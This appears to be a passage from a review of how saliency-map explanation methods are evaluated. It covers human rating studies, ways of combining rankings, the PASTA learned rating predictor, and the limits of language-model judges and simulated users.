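Combining results is even harder when they answer different questions. Samuel and colleagues collected ratings of justification and consistency, and also ran a task with right answers. Raters saw a photograph and four maps made by one method, one for each of the network's four most likely classes, and had to pick the map for the true class. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The paper's text gives the results for five of the nine methods.

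| Method | Justification (1–5) | Consistency (1–5) | True-class map found |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullGrad | 3.36 | 4.51 | 23.7% |
| Input gradient | 3.26 | 3.79 | 31.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 3.22 | 3.22 | 43.9% |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 3.15 | 3.92 | 35.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.11 | 3.82 | 22.2% |

Of the nine methods, FullGrad came second for justification and first for consistency, but people picked out its true-class map no better than by guessing. Grad-CAM did best on that task and worst for consistency.

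Even the two sets of ratings hardly agree. If d is the difference between a method's two places, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 · Σd² / (9 · (9² − 1)) = 1 − 6 · 94 / 720 ≈ 0.22

With nine methods, a correlation must reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant. Part of the disagreement is noise, because the justification averages are close together, but noise can't explain the 20-point difference between Grad-CAM and FullGrad in finding the true class.

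### A map that hardly changes with the class

FullGrad's results may be due to its maps for different classes looking alike. If all four maps highlight the animal in much the same way, raters can only guess which belongs to the true class. The same maps could still do well in the ratings, because a map for a wrong prediction would cover the animal and look reasonable, and maps of five birds of the same kind would all cover the same parts. Nobody has tested this explanation on the maps that Samuel and colleagues used, but several other results support it.

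FullGrad's design makes such maps likely. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, define the map as

S = ψ(∇f · x) + Σ over layers and feature maps of ψ(b)

Here ∇f · x is the input gradient times the pixel values, and b is the contribution of the biases, the constants the network adds at each layer. The function ψ removes the sign, rescales the values and stretches the result to the size of the photograph. Without the sign, evidence for a class looks the same as evidence against it. Adding up all the layers probably makes the classes even harder to tell apart, because a network's features are less specific to a class closer to the input, as Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) found in *There and Back Again*.

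Srinivas and Fleuret saw the effect of the sign themselves when they used the maps to choose which pixels to delete to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3. They measured how far the network's output shifted towards 3. The shift was 8.26 with the usual FullGrad, 12.93 with FullGrad when they kept the signs, and 11.92 with the plain input gradient. The results varied widely between images, so the order is uncertain. Keeping the signs made FullGrad worse in other tests, so removing them isn't simply a mistake.

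Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, measured the similarity directly on a VGG-16 network, the type Samuel and colleagues used. They compared each photograph's map for the most likely class with its map for the least likely one. The average correlation was 0.48 for FullGrad and 0.03 for Grad-CAM.

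They also played the pointing game on photographs with several kinds of object. With a separate map for each class, Grad-CAM hit the right object 74.1% of the time and FullGrad 58.4%. When they used the map for the top class every time, Grad-CAM's score fell to 48.9%, while FullGrad's fell less, to 50.5%. FullGrad's maps for different classes must often have pointed to the same object.

*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) also fits the pattern. It ranked the methods by sensitivity to the class in the order Grad-CAM, Contrastive Excitation Backprop, the input gradient and Integrated Gradients, the same order as in the true-class task.

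There are reasons for doubt, though. Khakzar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.44 for the input gradient, almost as high as FullGrad's, yet raters identified the input gradient's true-class map more often than FullGrad's and considered the method much less consistent. Samuel and colleagues suggest instead that broad regions helped people in the task and fine detail hindered them.

The four most likely classes are also harder to tell apart than the most and least likely ones. *CASE* (2025) reports that many activation-based methods, which build saliency maps from a network's feature maps, produce nearly identical maps for different classes. That may be why even Grad-CAM reached only 43.9%. If a network uses the same striped fur as evidence for both "bobcat" and "tiger", faithful maps for the two classes should look alike.

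Researchers could settle much of this by repeating the justification survey and secretly replacing some of the predicted-class maps with maps for an unrelated class, such as "whale" for the misclassified bobcat. If FullGrad's ratings stayed the same, they would have little to do with why the network chose "tiger".

### Weighted sums, dominance and separate rankings

Samuel and colleagues name GradientSHAP and FullGrad as methods that came out on top. This gives the two sets of ratings priority over the only task with right answers. A weighted sum makes such priorities explicit. It first puts each result on a scale from 0 to 1, for example with

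(result − worst result) / (best result − worst result)

and then adds up the results with weights that show how much each question matters. With equal weights, FullGrad wins among the five methods with published results on all three questions. If the true-class task has more than about 46% of the weight and the two ratings share the rest equally, Grad-CAM wins.

The choice of scale also implicitly weights the questions. In the formula above, the 0.25-point gap between the best and worst justification ratings counts as much as the 21.7-percentage-point gap in the true-class task. The alternative is to scale by the full range of possible answers, from 1 to 5 for ratings and from 0% to 100% for the task. Another option is the ideal point method, which picks the candidate closest to an imaginary one with the best result on every question. Stefanowski recommends this method for choosing between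 explanations of another kind.

| Method | Equal weights, worst to best result | Equal weights, full range | Distance from the ideal (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullGrad | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Input gradient | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1.15 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 0.44 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.16 | 0.48 | 1.51 |

Contrastive Excitation Backprop moves from fourth place to second when only the scale changes. The ideal point method selects the input gradient, which has no very bad result among its five, though none is the best. Stefanowski values this method because users don't have to state their preferences, but the way it measures distance still favours balanced candidates over those that excel on only some criteria.

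Counting which method does better on more questions avoids scales and weights, but it again produces a cycle. Contrastive Excitation Backprop beats the input gradient on two of the three questions, the input gradient beats Grad-CAM on two, and Grad-CAM beats Contrastive Excitation Backprop on two. Two of these three results depend on small differences in justification, so the cycle might disappear if the study were repeated. Still, it shows that the problem can occur with real raters as well as invented ones.

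A more modest approach is to look only for dominance, where one method is at least as good as another on every question and better on at least one. FullGrad and Contrastive Excitation Backprop both dominate Integrated Gradients, and the table contains no other cases of dominance. The four undominated methods form what Stefanowski calls a Pareto front, and choosing among them requires deciding what matters. Because dominance ignores the size of a gap, it is best to count only differences that are too large to be due to chance. Under that stricter rule, neither FullGrad nor Grad-CAM dominates the other, since each has a large lead on one question.

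Separate rankings suit most readers better than a total, because readers can look up the ranking for the question that matters to them. They can also set a minimum score for that question, which a weighted sum doesn't allow. Someone who wants to know why a network chose "tiger" over "bobcat" needs maps that differ visibly between the two classes. For that purpose, FullGrad's result in the true-class task should rule it out, despite its consistency rating of 4.51.

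## Can a trained model replace the raters?

A reliable ranking can take more than a thousand raters, and every new explanation method needs new ratings. Several research groups have therefore used AI models to predict people's answers. The largest such project is PASTA, for which Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) collected about 633,000 ratings and trained a model to predict them. Their paper, *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2026.

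### 633,000 ratings from 24 people

The researchers took 1,000 photographs from four image collections and applied 20 explanation methods to several classifiers, which gave 46 combinations of method and classifier. Fourteen of the methods produce saliency maps, and the other six list concepts such as "wheel" or "muzzle". Raters saw about 21 of the 46 explanations for each photograph, or 21,100 explanations in total. Five people answered six questions about each explanation on a five-point scale, which produced 633,000 ratings.

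| Question | Wording or content | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "consistent with how I would explain the predicted class" | Plausibility |
| 2 | Whether the explanation "can be trusted" | Trust |
| 3 | "easy to understand" | Clarity |
| 4 | Whether many people could understand it, whatever their background | Clarity for others |
| 5 | How much it changes after a slight change to the photograph that leaves the prediction the same | Stability (less change is better) |
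| 6 | How much it changes after a strong change that also alters the prediction | Response to a new prediction (more change is better) |

All 24 raters were based in India and aged 19 to 37. They had training beforehand and weekly meetings to clear up confusion. The preprint says that each rated 147 explanations, but the total works out to about 4,400 each. The averages should therefore be precise for these raters, but they may not hold for anyone else.

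For each method, the average answers to the first two questions differ by at most about 0.02 points. Raters apparently trusted an explanation to the extent that it matched their own. None of the questions measures faithfulness.

The table shows average plausibility ratings for some of the saliency methods on three networks. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, while ViT-B and CLIP use the newer transformer design.

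| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullGrad | 3.50 | 2.28 | – |
| Deep Feature Factorization | 3.41 | 3.03 | 3.22 |
| Score-CAM | 3.32 | 3.19 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 3.22 | 2.63 | 2.40 |
| EigenCAM | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.27 |
| SHAP | 3.00 | 3.10 | 3.14 |
| LIME | 2.51 | 3.00 | 2.75 |

FullGrad on ResNet-50 has the highest average of all 46 combinations, but it is near the bottom on ViT-B, a difference that a single ranking of methods would hide. Kazmierczak and colleagues say that raters tended to prefer methods like LIME and SHAP, based on how often these were among a rater's twelve favourites. The averages don't support this for LIME, which comes last among the saliency methods on ResNet-50. The researchers also report that people preferred saliency maps to lists of concepts, but if each combination counts equally, the average plausibility ratings are 2.83 for saliency maps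 and 2.84 for concepts.

FullGrad's win fits the earlier evidence that its maps hardly change with the class. On ResNet-50, raters saw less change in FullGrad's maps than in any other method's, both after slight changes to the photograph and after strong changes that altered the prediction. Little change in the map is good only in the first case.

### From a map to a predicted rating

The model that predicts these ratings, called the PASTA-score, works in four steps:

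1. Software draws the saliency map over the photograph as a heat map, much as the raters saw it.
2. The image encoder of a vision-language model, such as CLIP or SigLIP, turns this picture into a list of numbers. The encoder has already learned from a huge number of captioned pictures, and the researchers leave it unchanged.
3. The software appends the predicted class, coded as a 1 in that class's position and 0 everywhere else.
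4. A small neural network with two hidden layers turns the combined list into a score.

For lists of concepts, a text encoder replaces the image encoder.

The small network learns to predict the most common of the five ratings. If p_k is the predicted score for explanation k and m_k is the raters' most common answer, training minimises

L = L_cos + 0.001 · L_mse + 0.01 · L_rank

L_cos = 1 − Σ p_k·m_k / (√Σ p_k² · √Σ m_k²)

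L_mse = average of (p_k − m_k)²

L_rank = average over pairs (a, b) of max(0, −(p_a − p_b)(m_a − m_b))

The first term rewards scores that rise and fall in proportion to the ratings, and the second penalises the size of each error. The third penalises pairs in the wrong order and adds nothing for pairs in the right order. For example, if people rated two maps 4 and 2 but the model predicts 3 and 3.5, that pair adds −(3 − 3.5)(4 − 2) = 1 to the sum.

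The researchers kept the photographs and methods in the test set separate from those used in training. However, they split the 46 combinations, not the 20 methods, so the model could be trained on Grad-CAM maps from one network and tested on those from another.

### How well do the predictions agree with people?

Kazmierczak and colleagues measure agreement with the quadratic weighted kappa, which treats large disagreements as much worse than small ones. On a five-point scale, two answers that are i − j steps apart get the weight

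w(i,j) = 1 − (i − j)² / 16

so identical answers count 1, neighbouring answers 0.94, and opposite ends of the scale 0. If O(i,j) is the observed share of each pair of answers and E(i,j) the share expected by chance, then

κ = (Σ w·O − Σ w·E) / (1 − Σ w·E)

Kappa here is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between two sets of ratings to the average squared difference expected by chance. For example, if the average squared difference is 1 and randomly matched ratings would have 2, kappa is 0.5.

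The table compares the version of the predictor that uses SigLIP with the human raters.

| Question | Predictor | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plausibility | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| 2. Trust | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| 3. Clarity | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| 4. Clarity for others | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 5. Stability | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| 6. Response to a new prediction | 0.17 | 0.80 |

The human figures are probably too high. They compare a randomly chosen rater with the most common of the five answers. Nothing in the paper suggests that the researchers first removed that rater's own answer. If five people answered completely at random, each would agree with the most common answer at a kappa of about 0.32, because their own answer helps decide it.

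We can make a rough correction by treating kappa as a correlation and the majority answer as an average. If the correlation between any two raters is ρ, one rater's correlation with the average of all five is √((1 + 4ρ)/5), and with the average of the other four it is 2ρ/√(1 + 3ρ). The correction lowers a kappa of 0.85 to about 0.76 and one of 0.73 to about 0.56. People still agree with each other much better than the predictor agrees with them, but the gap is smaller than it appears in the table.

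A predictor that is often wrong about individual maps could still rank methods correctly, because random errors cancel out in an average over hundreds of maps. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, though. If the predictor overrates large highlighted areas, for example, every method that produces them scores too high, no matter how many photographs the researchers use.

### A claimed match with an earlier benchmark

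In the preprint, Kazmierczak and colleagues compared the predictor's scores with an earlier benchmark, which covers Grad-CAM and two methods whose saliency maps the predictor had not seen in training, RISE and Guided Backpropagation. Yang, Zheng and colleagues created the benchmark in *HSI* (2022). They tracked the eyes of people who were explaining in writing why a photograph deserved its label, then trained a model to predict where people would look. They ran the model on 1,000 new photographs and measured how much the three methods' maps differed from its predictions.

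| Method | Difference from predicted attention (lower is better) | PASTA-score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.442 | 3.113 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.703 | 3.150 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.890 | 1.846 |

The two rankings agree only on last place, although the preprint describes them as consistent. The benchmark puts RISE well ahead of Grad-CAM, while the predicted ratings put Grad-CAM ahead by 0.037 points. Even a perfect match would have been weak evidence, because it would have shown only that two models of human behaviour rank three methods in the same order. The AAAI version omits the comparison.

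### Maps optimised for predicted ratings

Once a model can predict ratings, researchers can also use it to change the maps. Kazmierczak and colleagues first had it choose the highest-scoring map for each photograph, and it chose FullGrad nearly half the time. They then used it to alter RISE, which normally weights each of its random masks by the classifier's probability for the class. The new weight for a mask is

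w = λ · S_PASTA + (1 − λ) · S_class

where S_PASTA is the predicted rating and S_class is the classifier's probability. With λ = 0 this is ordinary RISE, and with λ = 1 only the predicted rating counts. The AAAI version shows two examples.

| Photograph | Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home or hotel | Predicted rating | 4.13 | 4.19 | 4.32 |
| | Faithfulness | 0.098 | 0.087 | 0.033 |
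| Renaissance building | Predicted rating | 2.82 | 2.96 | 3.15 |
| | Faithfulness | 0.069 | 0.073 | 0.067 |

With λ = 1, the maps highlighted invented regions and left out others. For the photograph of the home or hotel, the predicted rating rose by 0.19 points while faithfulness fell by two thirds. Faithfulness hardly changed for the Renaissance building. Two photographs are too few to tell how often this happens, but there is good reason to expect it.

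The predictor receives the photograph, its map and the predicted class, but no information about the classifier. Two classifiers that label a photograph "wolf", one because of the animal and one because of the snow, therefore have the same highest-scoring map, which can't describe both of them. More ratings or a better encoder wouldn't help, because even a perfect predictor of human ratings would have this problem. The ratings for the plausibility question were also only weakly related to faithfulness, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.11 across four measures.

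The researchers address this by choosing a λ below 1, which keeps the class probability in the formula. They warn that λ = 1 neglects the model's true behaviour and may not give useful explanations. With λ = 0.7, the Renaissance map improved slightly on both measures, while the other map lost some faithfulness. The formula adds a rating on a five-point scale to a probability between 0 and 1, so λ = 0.7 doesn't simply mean 70% human preference. The remedy also works least well in cases where an accurate map matters most. For the wolf classifier, the class probability would favour masks that leave the snow visible, but the predicted rating would probably favour masks that show the animal, so any weight on the rating would help hide the classifier's reliance on snow.

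Optimising for a learned score sometimes works. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built scores for AI applications from fewer than 100 pieces of human feedback, and found that such a score could guide improvements as effectively as a result that can be checked directly. Their applications included travel planning, where people can judge whether a plan suits them. Raters of a saliency map can't judge whether it describes the classifier, so a score learned from their answers can't measure this.

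### Language models as judges

Researchers can also ask a general-purpose model to rate saliency maps, without training a predictor. *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) had vision-language models score Grad-CAM maps from 0 ("random attention") to 5 ("perfect attention"). On 200 images, these scores correlated more closely with the researchers' own than three computed metrics did, whose correlations were 0.35, 0.33 and 0.16. But the researchers wanted the models to judge whether a network focuses on the correct objects. A model that does this well judges plausibility, and would mark down a map that accurately shows a network relying on the snow, just as people might.

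Most comparisons between model judges and people are still small. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (2025) compared language-model judges with 38 participants, mainly researchers and students. *XAI-Arena* (2026), another framework for such judges, notes that results also depend on the prompt's wording and the choice of model.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) is the broadest test so far. It replaced participants with 14 models in adapted versions of five earlier studies of explanations. In some studies the models solved problems with the help of explanations, and in others they rated film recommendations or advice on how to get a loan. None of the studies included ratings of saliency maps of photographs. The rank correlation between the models' results and the human results averaged 0.65, ranging from 0.31 for the weakest model to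 0.88 for the best.

That average sounds better than it is. Three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and half of all possible orders of three conditions have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the right one. Kenny and colleagues also explain when a model is sure to get the order right. If e_A and e_B are the model's errors in its average scores for two explanations, and h_A and h_B are the human averages, the order is safe when

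|e_A − e_B| < |h_A − h_B|

A model that scores one style of explanation too high can reverse a small difference in human ratings, while one that scores both explanations too high by the same amount preserves their order. The best and worst methods in the 2021 justification ranking differed by 0.27 points, so a bias of 0.3 points towards the worst method's style could reverse their order.

Running a model hundreds of times doesn't replace asking hundreds of people. Repeated runs show how much one model's answers vary, and Kenny and colleagues note that this variation needn't match the differences between people. A narrow confidence interval from such runs may mean only that the model is consistent. Kenny and colleagues recommend using models alongside user studies, for example to decide which methods to test on people.

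### Simulated users can bypass the explanation

A language model can also replace the participants in an objective user test and predict a classifier's output. The score measures how useful the explanations are, but only if the language model's predictions depend on them.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models as simulated users, which try to predict the decisions of a text classifier, such as one that guesses a person's profession from a short biography. The classifier had got half of the test examples wrong, so a simulated user that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, language models scored above 70% with only the class names and a description of the task, without any explanations or examples of the classifier's decisions. They must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, presumably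 because the same texts misled them.

Explanations added little to these scores. One method described the class "dentist" with words like "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another used "Professor" and "Scholarship" as evidence against that class. Both averaged 0.712 on the three professions in that test. The gains were clearest for easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the language models couldn't solve the task as easily without explanations.

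Replacing the class names with labels like "Class_0" makes the language model work out what each class means, but an explanation can then score well just by giving away the hidden name. Poché and colleagues showed this with an explanation that linked "Class_0" to the word "surgeon" and was designed to reveal nothing about how the classifier works. It beat every real concept-based method. Saliency maps can give away the answer in a similar way, so *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* withheld them while people made their predictions.

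Poché and colleagues recommend including such an empty explanation in every test with hidden names, choosing tasks that the language model can't already solve, and using more examples of the classifier's errors. They tested only language models with up to 15 billion parameters, without step-by-step reasoning. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at solving the task without them.

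A model judge can do more when it can check an explanation against the picture. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) studied written explanations from vision-language models for people who can't see the picture. Their judge turns an explanation into yes-or-no questions about the picture and counts how many details it can confirm. A second score measures how well the explanation rules out other answers. When participants saw the product of the two scores, they were 11.1 percentage points more accurate at telling right answers from wrong ones and believed wrong answers less often.

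This judge checks claims about the picture, not about how the model reached its answer. To check a saliency map in a comparable way, the judge would need access to the classifier to mask the highlighted pixels and test whether the prediction changes.
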